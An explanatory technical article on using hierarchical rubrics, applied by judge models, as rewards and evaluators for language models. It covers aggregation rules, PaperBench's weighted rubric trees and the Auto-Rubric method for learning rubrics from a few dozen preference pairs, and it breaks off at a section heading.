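# Hierarchical Rubrics as Reward Functions and Evaluators for Language Models

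## What is a hierarchical rubric, and what does it replace?

A rubric is a written set of criteria for judging an answer. A hierarchical rubric arranges its criteria in two or more levels, with a few broad qualities (dimensions) at the top and concrete requirements (checks) under each one. Developers of large language models use rubrics to evaluate a model's answers and, increasingly, to train the model. In both cases, a second language model, called the judge, usually applies the rubric. The judge's verdict is used as a score in evaluation or as a reward in training, which is the number the model learns to increase.

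Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, print a complete example with five dimensions and four checks under each. The first dimension is factual accuracy and consistency with the context. Its checks come to this:

- Key facts such as names, numbers, dates and attributions are correct, and the answer makes no confident claim without support.
- The answer does not contradict itself about people, causes or constraints.
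- On questions of history, fictional lore or technical detail, the answer keeps to well-grounded claims and admits uncertainty instead of guessing.
- Where the prompt leaves something open, the answer states an assumption, asks a question or gives a conditional reply, and invents nothing.

The other four dimensions cover clarity, completeness, compliance with the user's explicit requirements, and faithfulness to the prompt's tone and setting. Xie and colleagues' method, Auto-Rubric, derived the whole text from 70 human comparisons of answers without training any model.

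Given only the dimension, a judge would have to decide what accuracy involves. The checks narrow this down but still require some judgement. The first check requires verifying dates but doesn't supply them, so the judge must already know them. It also combines two requirements, correct facts and no unsupported claims, and an answer can meet one while failing the other.

### Where a reward comes from

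In reinforcement learning, the policy (the model being trained) writes an answer to a prompt. A scoring function gives the answer a number, which is the only training signal about the answer's quality. An optimiser then adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

For some tasks, a short program can compute the reward by running code against unit tests or comparing the answer to a maths problem with the known solution. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that such checkers need a correct answer or an exact specification to compare with. A request to explain blockchain to one's grandparents has neither. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use that request in *RubricBench* to illustrate requirements that a prompt leaves unstated. A good explanation avoids jargon, even though the user didn't ask for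 that.

The usual substitute has been to learn the score from comparisons. A person reads a prompt and two answers and marks the better one; the two answers and the label form a preference pair. A reward model is a neural network that learns from many such pairs to score any answer. Typically it is a language model with a final layer that outputs a single number in place of text. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, links the scores to the choices. If $r(x, y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

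$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of two points gives 0.88. Training minimises $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ over all pairs. A pair ordered correctly by two points adds about 0.13 to this loss, while one ordered wrongly by two points adds about 2.13, so mistakes affect training more. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that only differences matter, because adding the same constant to every score changes no probability. A score of 7 can therefore be interpreted only relative to other scores.

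The labels are also noisy. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) puts the maximum accuracy on several older preference datasets at 60 to 70%, because the people who label them disagree with one another.

Work on rubrics often uses two training methods. One is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which scores several answers that the policy generates for one prompt. It then subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers above the average more likely and answers below it less likely. For example, scores of 1, 1, 0 and 0 become +1, +1, −1 and −1. If all four scores are equal, they provide no training signal.

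Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains directly on preference pairs, without scores or a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the starting model as a reference. A judge can apply a rubric to produce scores for GRPO or preference labels for DPO.

Using a model as the judge is far cheaper than paying people to compare answers. Lambert estimates that one human comparison in 2026 costs around a dollar or more, and one from a capable model less than a cent. In the simplest arrangement, the judge receives the prompt, the two answers and a short instruction. An influential instruction, from the chat test MT-Bench, lists six factors to consider, including helpfulness, accuracy and depth. The judge must also avoid favouring an answer for its length or position, and give a brief explanation before the verdict.

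### What the older options hide

A reward model's standards are encoded only in a very large set of weights. Xie and colleagues call it a black box because no one can tell from the weights whether it rewards accuracy or length. Its faults can be found only by testing it. *RM-Bench* (2024) reports a test of nearly 40 reward models, in which even the best struggled to beat chance when the style of the answers pointed to the wrong choice.

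An opaque reward model can still be accurate, though, even if its users get no statement of the standards behind its scores. In the later comparison by Xie and colleagues, the strongest version of Skywork-Reward-V2, a newer reward model, scores 96% overall on RM-Bench, higher than any judge using one of their rubrics.

An unguided judge leaves its standards unstated in a different way. The MT-Bench instruction mentions depth and creativity without defining or ranking them, so what counts depends on the judge's own weighting. The judge writes an explanation, but Zhang and colleagues warn that it can be a rationalisation made afterwards to fit a biased choice.

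On Zhang and colleagues' test, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the human label on 40.2% of pairs when it judged without a rubric. Random guessing would agree on 50%. The researchers deliberately kept pairs in which the worse answer is much longer, better formatted or more confident in tone, so a judge that favors polish will score below chance on those pairs. The result is good evidence that polish can decide a verdict, but it doesn't measure how often that happens in ordinary use.

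### What a rubric promises

Xie and colleagues describe the move to rubrics as a change of parameters. To fit a reward model to preference pairs, a developer adjusts its weights. To fit a rubric, a developer keeps the judge's weights as they are and adjusts a text $R$:

$$P_R(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \text{Judge}(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x, y^+, y^-, R),$$

where $y^+$ is the answer that people preferred and $y^-$ the one they rejected. The judge here returns a choice rather than a calibrated probability, so in practice the method counts how many pairs the judge gets right.

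Xie and colleagues call the resulting rubric interpretable, editable and portable, meaning that a person can read it and see why one answer beat another. A developer who disagrees with a check can rewrite it, which changes the verdicts without retraining. The same text will also work when a different model applies it.

These are claims about behaviour, and writing the rubric in English does not establish them. The formula still includes a judge model whose weights nobody can read. The judge may apply a check incorrectly or not at all, or it may pick an answer on other grounds and then cite the check. The rubric makes part of the standard explicit, but experiments are needed to determine how much.

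### Kinds of rubric

The example from Xie and colleagues is a general rubric, with the same text for every prompt. A task-specific rubric covers a single prompt. Lambert gives one for a museum curator who wants five obscure artefacts for an exhibition on ancient mysteries. Its ten items include requirements that the answer give exactly five artefacts, that each come from a different culture and period, and that each have a short account of its historical significance. A general rubric can include an item on following the user's instructions, but it cannot require exactly five artefacts. However, every prompt in the training data needs its own task-specific rubric, in practice written by another language model, and Lambert notes that the costs add up.

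*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) places general and task-specific rubrics on one scale, using notation from Bayesian statistics. A general rubric corresponds to a prior $P(R)$, a view of what matters before any prompt arrives. A task-specific rubric corresponds to a draw from $P(R \mid x)$, the same view after the prompt $x$ is known. A rubric for one field, such as medicine, falls between them. Most of the methods surveyed have a model write one rubric per prompt, and the notation does not imply that anyone computes these probabilities.

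The museum rubric is flat because its ten items form a single list. Each item has a tag, "Hard Rule" or "Principle", that sets its priority, but the rubric doesn't group the items under broader qualities. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) borrow terms from educational assessment to describe different kinds of rubric. A holistic rubric gives one overall judgement, an analytic rubric scores several dimensions separately, and an atomic rubric consists of minimal yes-or-no propositions. In these terms, a hierarchical rubric has analytic dimensions at the top and atomic checks beneath them. Real rubrics fit this definition loosely. The first check above, for example, combines two requirements.

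Xie and colleagues argue that a flat list of unrelated checks can fragment the judge's reasoning, and that grouping checks into dimensions keeps it coherent by tying each broad assessment to specific evidence. A sceptic can answer that the judge receives the same requirements either way, and that a heading adds no information about what a good answer is. Settling this requires comparing grouped and ungrouped versions of the same checks, with identical wording.

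### Origins

Rubrics come from education, where they turn an examiner's unspoken sense of quality into criteria that different examiners can apply consistently. According to Chen and colleagues, rubrics serve the same purpose for language models, where a judge applies the criteria to model outputs.

Large-scale use of written standards in training language models began with Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. Its researchers wrote a list of principles, called the constitution. A model first revised its own answers using one principle after another, and the revised answers became training data. In a second stage, a model used principles from the list to choose the better of two answers, and those choices became preference pairs. A reward model trained on these pairs still produced the score, so the principles influenced the policy indirectly.

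According to Shan and Shao, Rule Based Rewards (Mu et al., 2024) showed that developers can combine rules written in ordinary language into a direct reward for safe behaviour. Rubrics as Rewards (Gunjal et al., 2025) scores each answer against a task-specific rubric and trains the policy on those scores with GRPO. Lambert links the timing of this work to the success of training on tasks that a program can check. From late 2024, researchers were looking for ways to extend that success to other prompts, and rubrics offered criteria that were nearly as checkable.

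### The standard tests

Research on rubrics repeatedly uses seven tests. Five measure how often a reward model or a judge picks the answer the test's makers marked as better. The other two, HealthBench and Arena-Hard, grade the answers a policy writes.

- RewardBench, by Lambert and colleagues, offers two answers per prompt in chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning, so random choice scores 50%.
- *RewardBench 2* (2025), by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, has 1,865 prompts in six domains, most with one right answer among four (random choice scores 25%), plus a "Ties" section for questions with several equally good answers; models score about 20 points lower on it than on RewardBench.
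- *RM-Bench* tests whether a reward model notices subtle differences in content and resists differences in style.
- *JudgeBench* (2024) tests judges, and also reward models, on 350 hard pairs in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding; the survey *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) stresses that its labels follow objective correctness instead of taste.
- RubricBench, by Zhang and colleagues, has 1,147 pairs, each with a yes-or-no rubric of two to ten items that human annotators wrote from the prompt alone, without seeing the answers.
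- HealthBench consists of health conversations with rubrics that physicians wrote and weighted by importance, as *Rubricon* (2026) describes it.
- Arena-Hard reports how often a judge prefers a policy's answers to those of GPT-4-0314, an early version of GPT-4, and a style-controlled version of the figure corrects for advantages such as sheer length.

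## How do verdicts on separate checks become one score?

A judge that applies the five-dimension rubric of Xie and colleagues one check at a time produces twenty yes-or-no verdicts. An aggregation rule combines these verdicts into the single number needed for training or for ranking models. Two developers who use the same checks and the same judge can still rank two answers in opposite orders if their aggregation rules differ.

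### Adding up the checks

The most common rule is additive. Each check $j$ has a weight $w_j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets the check and 0 if it doesn't. The score is the weight of the checks met divided by the total weight:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}.$$

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, call this explicit aggregation. Dividing by the total keeps every score between 0 and 1, so scores for a prompt with 7 checks and a prompt with 20 are on the same scale. If the only check is whether the answer matches a known solution, the formula reduces to the pass-or-fail reward used for maths problems.

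In their experiments, a language model labels each check Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall, and the researchers set the weights by hand at 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. In a rubric with two Essential checks and one of each other kind, the weights total 3.9. An answer that misses only one Essential check scores 2.9/3.9, or 0.74. An answer that misses only the Important and Optional checks scores the same. An Essential check therefore counts for more than any other kind, but an answer can fail one and still get most of the score.

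*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) lists other methods for setting weights, which learn them from preference data, derive them from correlations among the checks or adjust them during training. Any of these methods can be used with any aggregation rule.

Faults need separate treatment, and there are two ways to handle them. Gunjal and colleagues phrase a pitfall positively, as in "The response avoids misinformation", so that an answer earns points by avoiding it. The alternative is to describe the fault itself and give it a negative weight. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) writes that version as

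$$r(x,y) = \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\!\left(\frac{\sum_{j} w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}\right).$$

Only positive weights count in the denominator, and clipping raises any score below 0 to 0. Suppose a rubric has two good points worth 5 and 3 and a fault worth −4. An answer with both good points and the fault scores 4/8, or 0.50. If the rubric instead uses positive phrasing and gives 4 points for avoiding the fault, the same answer gets 8 of 12 points, or 0.67. An answer with neither the good points nor the fault scores 0 under negative weights but 0.33 under positive phrasing, because it gets the 4 points for avoiding the fault.

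This difference mostly disappears in GRPO training, because both versions shift and rescale the same net total, and GRPO's standardisation undoes that. The difference remains when a negative total is clipped. An answer with the 3-point merit and the fault has a net total of −1, which is clipped to 0, the same score as the empty answer. With positive phrasing, the faulty answer scores 0.25 and the empty one 0.33.

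If a rubric lists only faults, the denominator would be zero. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) handles this case by starting the score at 1 and subtracting the triggered faults' share of the total penalty weight. The Autorubric framework, which is separate from Xie and colleagues' Auto-Rubric, also accepts graded verdicts between 0 and 1, and a "cannot assess" verdict that the developer can either leave out of the sum or count as a failure.

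When verdicts are graded, equal weights don't guarantee equal influence. Suppose a judge gives 0.95 to answers that meet one check and 0.05 to answers that don't, but only 0.6 and 0.4 on a second check. Meeting the first check then raises the score by 0.9 times its weight, and meeting the second raises it by 0.2 times its weight, even though the judge correctly distinguishes the answers that meet each check from those that don't. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* is named for this imbalance. The RLVR² method avoids it by keeping only each check's ranking of the answers in a group.

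### Leaving the weighing to the judge

Under implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric and returns one score. Gunjal and colleagues give the judge the prompt, the answer and all the checks with their labels, ask for a rating from 1 to 10, and rescale it to lie between 0 and 1. Nobody has to choose numerical weights, and the judge can allow for a failure so serious that the other checks hardly matter. However, a reader can't recompute the score, because the judge gives no separate verdicts to add up. Gunjal and colleagues consider fixed weights more interpretable but brittle and hard to tune, and they leave the choice to the developer.

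A single rating is also coarse. Rao and Callison-Burch warn that a model asked for a direct score can settle on one value, such as 3 on a five-point scale. Responses then tie, which leaves GRPO with little to learn from.

Collecting separate verdicts can take more calls to the judge. The Autorubric framework calls the judge once for each check, so that its verdict on one doesn't influence its verdict on the next. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, get all the verdicts for an answer in one call and then combine them into a score. The number of calls and the aggregation rule are therefore separate choices.

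The third option is pairwise comparison. The judge reads the rubric and two answers and picks the better one, as in Xie and colleagues' formula. As with implicit aggregation, the judge weighs the criteria internally, but it outputs a choice instead of a score. GRPO requires a score for each answer, so it would need a further rule, such as counting each answer's wins against the rest of its group. Pairwise choices can also be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, which cannot happen with scores.

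A developer can also compare two answers by scoring each separately and preferring the higher-scoring one. Gunjal and colleagues test judges this way on HealthBench prompts, pairing an answer that practitioners approved with a deliberately altered one. The result depends on the scoring rule as well as the judge.

### What grouping changes

Now put every check under exactly one dimension. Let $W_d$ be the total weight of the checks in dimension $d$, and let $r_d$ be the additive score computed on those checks alone. Xia and colleagues show that the flat additive score can be rewritten as

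$$r(x,y) = \sum_d \frac{W_d}{\sum_{d'} W_{d'}}\; r_d(x,y).$$

The product $W_d\, r_d$ is the weight of the checks met in dimension $d$, and summing it over all dimensions gives the numerator of the flat formula. A flat weighted sum is therefore a weighted mean of dimension scores, with each dimension weighted by the total weight of its checks. Adding headings to the list changes the score only if the headings change the judge's verdicts.

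The identity also shows that when all checks have equal weight, a dimension with more checks has more influence on the score. A rubric writer who thinks of ten checks for style and two for accuracy has made style five times as important as accuracy, perhaps without meaning to.

Two other rules make the grouping count. The equal-dimension rule takes the plain average of the dimension scores, however many checks each contains:

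$$r_{\text{equal}} = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D} r_d.$$

The conjunctive rule gives a dimension its full weight if the answer meets all of its checks, and nothing otherwise. In the form used by *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, it is

$$r_{\text{conj}} = \frac{\sum_d W_d \prod_{j \in d} q_j}{\sum_d W_d},$$

where $q_j$ is 1 if the answer meets check $j$. For a check that describes a fault, $q_j$ is 1 if the fault is absent, and its weight enters $W_d$ as a positive number.

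Suppose a user asks whether two medicines are safe to take together. Dimension A, safety, has two checks of weight 6: the answer states that the medicines interact, and it advises asking a pharmacist first. Dimension B, background, has five checks of weight 2, such as whether the answer explains what each medicine treats. Answer X meets both safety checks and one background check. Answer Y advises asking a pharmacist and meets all five background checks, but never mentions the interaction.

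| Rule | Answer X | Answer Y | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | (12 + 2)/22 = 0.64 | (6 + 10)/22 = 0.73 | Y |
| Equal-dimension | (1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.60 | (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75 | Y |
| Conjunctive | 12/22 = 0.55 | 10/22 = 0.45 | X |

The equal-dimension rule is still a weighted sum of the seven checks, with a weight of 0.25 for each safety check and 0.10 for each background check. If safety carries a share $a$ of the total weight, X scores $a + 0.2(1-a)$ and Y scores $0.5a + (1-a)$. X scores higher than Y only when $a$ is above 8/13, about 0.62. Since $a$ is 0.55 under the additive rule and 0.50 under the equal-dimension rule, Y scores higher under both.

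Under the conjunctive rule, X scores $a$ and Y scores $1-a$, so X leads whenever safety has more weight than background. Here safety has only slightly more, 12 points to 10. With equal weights, the answers would tie.

The conjunctive rule discards a lot of information. Y gets no credit for the safety check it meets, and an answer that met four of the five background checks would get nothing for them. In this example, the additive rule can give twelve different scores and the conjunctive rule only four, which makes ties more likely. The conjunctive rule also compounds the judge's mistakes. If the judge has a 90% chance of recognising each met check, independently of the others, an answer that meets all five background checks gets credit for them only 59% of the time. A high score on one dimension can still make up for a low score on another, because the rule still adds the dimensions' weights.

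*Mind2Web 2* (2025), a test of agents that search the web, combines partial credit with compulsory checks. Its rubrics are trees in which some nodes are "critical". If an agent fails a critical node, the node's parent fails too, while other nodes allow partial credit. If the statement about the interaction is the only critical check in the medicine example, Y loses all its credit for safety and falls to 10/22, while X keeps the credit for its one background check and stays at 14/22.

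Some checks make sense only if the answer has passed another check. In a task from *Mind2Web 2*, an agent must find a certain paper and then its first author's email address, and an address from the wrong paper is useless. A flat sum of the verdicts would still give credit for that address. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) addresses this by building a graph of the dependencies among a prompt's checks and computing the reward from the graph.

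### Weights in a deeper tree

A rubric can have more than two levels. The best-known large example is *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a test from OpenAI in which an AI agent has to reproduce a machine-learning paper from scratch. It covers 20 papers from a 2024 conference, each with its own rubric. The top node of each rubric states that the agent has reproduced the paper's core contributions. The nodes below break this into smaller outcomes, until each is small enough for an expert who knows the paper to check in under 15 minutes. Together, the 20 rubrics have 8,316 of these final checks, called leaves.

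The judge marks only the leaves, as met or not met. Every node has a weight for its importance relative to the other nodes under the same parent. A parent's score is the weighted average of its children's scores, calculated level by level up to the top of the tree. *SLR-Eval* (2026), a test of software design that borrows this structure, gives an example of a node with three leaves weighted 2, 1 and 3. An agent that meets the first and third gets (2 + 0 + 3)/6, or 0.83. *SLR-Eval* also gives −1 to a leaf that the agent's design contradicts. If the design contradicted the second leaf, the node would score (2 − 1 + 3)/6, or 0.67.

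A leaf's share of a paper's score is the product of the weight fractions along its path to the top. Suppose a leaf has weight 2, and the weights of the leaf and its siblings total 5. Its parent has weight 1 out of 4, and the branch above that has weight 3 out of 6. The leaf is then worth 2/5 × 1/4 × 3/6, or 5% of the paper's score. PaperBench gives its 20 papers equal weight in the final score, so the leaf is worth 0.25% of that score.

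Each of PaperBench's 20 rubrics accounts for 1/20, or 5%, of the result. The smallest rubric has 69 leaves, which average about 0.07% of the result each, and the largest has 1,963, which average 0.0025% each. If all 8,316 leaves were weighted equally in one flat list, the largest rubric would account for 24% of the result instead of 5%.

Sibling weights keep a branch from dominating just because it has many leaves. Adding a leaf reduces the weights of its siblings but doesn't change the weights of other branches. A tree of weighted averages is still equivalent to a flat weighted sum, where each leaf's weight is the product of the weights along its path, so an agent can make up for failure in one branch with success in another.

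A single score can hide large differences between kinds of checks, as it does in PaperBench. Each leaf of its rubrics checks whether the agent wrote the right code, whether the code ran, or whether the results match the paper. Starace and colleagues included the first two kinds to reward partial progress. The best agent in their main 2025 experiment, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0% overall, but 35.4% on the code leaves, 1.8% on running the code and 0.7% on matching results. The overall score therefore doesn't mean that the agent replicated a fifth of the findings. The researchers note that their trees don't specify which requirements depend on which, and they suggest dependency graphs as a remedy.

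### How good the judge was, and what the trees cost

Starace and colleagues checked the judge by grading each leaf of partial replications of five papers by hand and comparing its verdicts with their own. The judge they chose, OpenAI's o3-mini, matched the human grade on 83% of leaves, averaged over papers, compared with 48% for random marking. The larger OpenAI model o1 reached 84%, but cost $830 per paper, compared with $66 for o3-mini.

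Agreement, measured by F1, varied with the type of leaf. F1 combines the share of leaves passed by the judge that were truly met with the share of truly met leaves that the judge passed. A perfect judge would score 1. o3-mini scored 0.94 on leaves about matching results, 0.82 on those about running the code and 0.72 on those about writing it. It was least reliable on the code-writing leaves, which gave the best agent nearly all its points. Random errors partly cancel when hundreds of verdicts are combined up the tree, but a judge that is too lenient with code will inflate the total.

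In a preliminary experiment on one submission, Starace and colleagues merged the lower levels of the tree, so that the judge had to rate whole branches with a number between 0 and 1. The submission scored 0.25 with all 361 leaves, 0.30 with 30 items at a tenth of the cost, and 0.48 with 9 items. When the judge rated the entire rubric as one item, which amounts to implicit aggregation, the score was 0.93. The same judge, reading the same requirements, gave much higher scores as it did more of the aggregation itself, though one submission can't establish a general rule.

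Each rubric tree took many tens of hours of labour, spread over several weeks from first reading to final approval. Two engineers drafted it, and one of the paper's original authors then reviewed and corrected it under a formal agreement. The team approached 42 authors to find 20 who would take part. The team found it hard to train other people to write rubrics of the same quality. The best models of early 2025, such as o1, could summarise papers well but couldn't write a reliable rubric from start to finish.

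## How can a rubric be learned from a few dozen preference pairs?

PaperBench's rubric trees took weeks of expert work, and each tree serves a single task. Auto-Rubric is meant to produce a general rubric that no expert has to write. A language model drafts criteria from preference pairs, a judge tests each draft, and a selection step keeps the criteria that differ most from one another. Xie and colleagues stopped after 70 pairs. On RewardBench 2, Alibaba's open 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, using the resulting rubric, outscored a reward model trained on 26 million pairs.

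### A search over sentences

Small adjustments work for a reward model's weights but not for sentences, because there is no series of small steps from "prefer concise answers" to "prefer detailed answers". Xie and colleagues therefore search for the set of sentences $R$ with which the judge gets the most pairs right:

$$R^* \approx \arg\max_{R \subseteq \mathcal{R}_{\text{pool}}} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\text{the judge, using } R, \text{ picks } y_i^+ \text{ over } y_i^-\big].$$

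$\mathcal{R}_{\text{pool}}$ is a pool of candidate criteria, and the bracket counts 1 for a correct choice and 0 for a wrong one.

Testing every possible set of criteria is infeasible. There are more than $10^{27}$ ways to pick 20 criteria from a pool of 200, and testing each set would mean judging every pair again. Auto-Rubric instead solves two easier problems, first finding criteria that explain one pair at a time and then reducing the pool.

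### Drafting criteria from one pair

The method draws pairs in batches of ten, mainly from HelpSteer3-Preference, an open collection of human comparisons from which Xie and colleagues took 4,626 training pairs. For each pair, a language model reads the prompt, both answers and the label, and proposes criteria that would rank the answers correctly. A judge then applies those criteria to the same pair. If the judge picks the wrong answer, the model receives the failed criteria and feedback on the error, and writes new criteria, for up to ten rounds. The criteria from all the pairs go into the pool.

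The first version's printed rubric includes an example in which a user writes only "Thank you". The answer should acknowledge the message briefly, invite further questions, and not assume that the user is a student or a lawyer. Presumably the rejected answer in that pair made such an assumption.

With the unrevised rubrics, the judge picked the answer labelled as preferred on 86.1% of HelpSteer3 pairs. This rose to 92.7% after two rounds of revision and to 95.8% after the last round. On a second dataset, UltraFeedback-Binarized, it rose from 93.9% to 99.2%. GPT-4 scored the answers in that dataset, and Xie and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's labels are more consistent than human ones.

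The rates are high partly because the test is easy. The model that writes the criteria is told which answer won, so it can describe the winner, and the judge checks that description on the same pair. A criterion based on an accidental feature of the winner passes as easily as one based on its real merit.

### Keeping the criteria that differ

The same faults recur across pairs, so the pool fills with near-duplicates. To measure the overlap, Auto-Rubric converts each criterion into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. For a set of $n$ criteria, let $G$ be the $n \times n$ matrix that holds the dot product of every two embeddings. The coding rate of the set is

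$$\text{coding rate} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\log\det\Big(I_n + \frac{G}{n\,\varepsilon^{2}}\Big),$$

where $I_n$ is the identity matrix, with 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, and $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance. The measure comes from information theory, where it estimates the cost of encoding the vectors with an error no larger than the tolerance. For vectors of length 1, each entry of $G$ is the cosine of the angle between two criteria: 1 for duplicates and 0 for unrelated criteria. The determinant grows with the volume that the vectors span, and vectors pointing in nearly the same direction span very little.

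With a tolerance of 0.5, $1/\varepsilon^2$ is 4, and one criterion scores $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1+4)$, or 0.805. Two unrelated criteria give a matrix with 3 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. Its determinant is 9, so the score is 1.099. If the two criteria have a cosine similarity of 0.8, the off-diagonal entries become 1.6 and the determinant falls to 6.44.

| Change to the set | New score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
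| First criterion | 0.805 | 0.805 |
| Second criterion, unrelated to the first | 1.099 | 0.294 |
| Second criterion, cosine 0.8 with the first | 0.931 | 0.127 |
| Duplicate added to two unrelated criteria | 1.073 | −0.025 |

A greedy algorithm builds the set of criteria by repeatedly adding the one with the largest gain, and it stops when the best remaining gain falls below a threshold. It then selects again from the chosen criteria and those from the next batch of pairs. On HelpSteer3, the process ended after seven batches, or 1.5% of the available pairs, once the gain had stayed below 0.002 for two batches in a row.

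Xie and colleagues take this early stop as evidence that a small sample captures the core of human preferences. But the formula divides by $n$, so gains shrink as the set grows, even when no criteria overlap. In the example, a third unrelated criterion adds 0.172 and a fourth adds 0.115, and no number of criteria can bring the total to 2. The 43rd would add less than 0.002 even if it had nothing in common with the other 42. With a smaller tolerance, gains would fall below the threshold later. A low gain is therefore partly a sign that the set is already large, and the other 4,556 pairs might still yield new criteria.

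Selection also doesn't use the labels. The coding rate scores a criterion by how much it differs from the others, whether or not it predicts which answers people prefer. A criterion that fits only one strange pair can therefore score as well as an important one that happened to come up in only one pair. Embeddings can place opposites close together, since "prefer longer answers" and "prefer shorter answers" share a topic and most of their words. The algorithm could then drop one as redundant without checking which one the labels support.

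### From sixty criteria to five dimensions

A language model then merges the remaining criteria, about 60, into at most five dimensions with concrete checks under each. The model is told to produce dimensions that are independent, don't contradict one another and need no outside information. The rubric of 20 checks described earlier came from HelpSteer3. The UltraFeedback rubric has 25 checks and much the same dimensions, except that ethical responsibility replaces faithfulness to tone and setting.

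In a second compression, the model reduces the 60 criteria to 20 checks, this time with no formula to determine what it keeps. The published algorithm returns the final wording without testing it again on the training pairs, so only the rubric's early drafts have been checked against the preference labels.

The first version of *Auto-Rubric* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025) called the dimensions "themes" and the checks "tips". Many tips were specific to one prompt. One was to credit *Steamboat Willie* when a question was about early cartoons with synchronised sound, and another covered the lore of the video game *Undertale*. Such tips are of little direct use on other prompts. The revised version has general checks instead, though Xie and colleagues still argue that details from one prompt can help a judge with others by analogy.

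The judge's instructions also changed. In the first version, the judge selected the criteria that suited the prompt, chose the answer that met the most of them, and could declare a tie. In the revision, the judge must rank the answers by the criteria, with no equal ranks, but the instructions don't specify how to weigh one criterion against another. The revision also describes drafting and selection as a loop repeated for every batch, whereas the first abstract presented them as two stages.

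### Inverse Constitutional AI

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (ICAI; Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) had already turned a few dozen preference labels into text. It reverses Constitutional AI by starting from the labels and searching for a short list of principles with which a model can reproduce them. A model proposes principles for individual pairs, and a clustering step keeps one from each group of similar principles. The model then applies each principle to the training pairs. ICAI discards principles relevant to fewer than 10% of the pairs and ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes.

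ICAI tests each principle on many pairs, while Auto-Rubric checks a criterion only on the pair it came from. This is hard to reconcile with Xie and colleagues' claim that ICAI "often lacks verification". ICAI does lack Auto-Rubric's loop for rewriting failed criteria.

Findeis and colleagues also ran a control in which they reversed the labels in a set of human comparisons, so that the correct choice was always the answer people had rejected. Without any principles, GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed labels. With principles learned from 65 reversed pairs, it agreed with 66% of the labels on 65 new pairs. GPT-4o usually chose the opposite answers on its own, so the principles must have carried information from the pairs. Auto-Rubric's benchmarks separate such information from the judge's existing preferences less cleanly, because an unguided judge already agrees with most of their labels.

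### What the learned rubrics achieved

Xie and colleagues tested Auto-Rubric on RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. They mainly compare Qwen3-8B with Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a reward model built on the same base model.

| System | Preference pairs | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no rubric | 0 | 74.37% | 86.90% |
| Qwen3-8B with a learned rubric | 70 | 80.91% | 88.28% |
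| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 26 million | 78.20% | 82.60% |

The rubric adds 6.5 points on RewardBench 2 and 1.4 on RM-Bench. The source of the pairs makes little difference overall. With the largest judge, Qwen3-235B, the rubric learned from human labels averages 89.07% over the four tests, and the one learned from GPT-4's labels averages 89.10%.

With the rubric, Qwen3-32B's accuracy on RewardBench 2 rises by 25 points on the Ties section, 10 on safety and 9 on factuality, but by less than one point on mathematics and on Focus, the section that tests whether an answer stays on topic. On the hard chat questions of RM-Bench, where style favours the wrong answer, its accuracy rises from 37% to 51%. The rubric appears to help most where the judge's standards are unclear or style misleads it. It helps little on mathematics because reminding a judge to check a proof for errors is of little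 use if the judge can't find them.

Ablations remove or replace one part of a method at a time to show how much each part contributes. The figures match Qwen3-32B's scores without a rubric, which are 75.55% on RewardBench 2 and 85.67% on RM-Bench.

| Variant | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| One draft per pair, no revision | 79.84% | 86.07% |
| Revision without seeing the failed criteria | 81.98% | 85.79% |
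| Random selection in place of coding rate | 79.11% | 86.80% |
| Full method | 82.27% | 88.11% |

On RewardBench 2, randomly chosen criteria achieve more than half of the full method's gain over the unguided judge, and single drafts achieve nearly two thirds. Much of the benefit therefore comes from simply giving the judge a reasonable set of criteria. There is mixed evidence for showing the model its failed criteria, which adds 2.3 points on RM-Bench but only 0.29 on RewardBench 2, or about five of 1,865 prompts.

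Coding-rate selection beats random selection by 3.2 points on one test and 1.3 on the other. This supports removing duplicates, but random selection is a weak baseline. A stronger baseline would choose criteria by how well they predict the labels, as ICAI does.

### Do 70 pairs rival 26 million?

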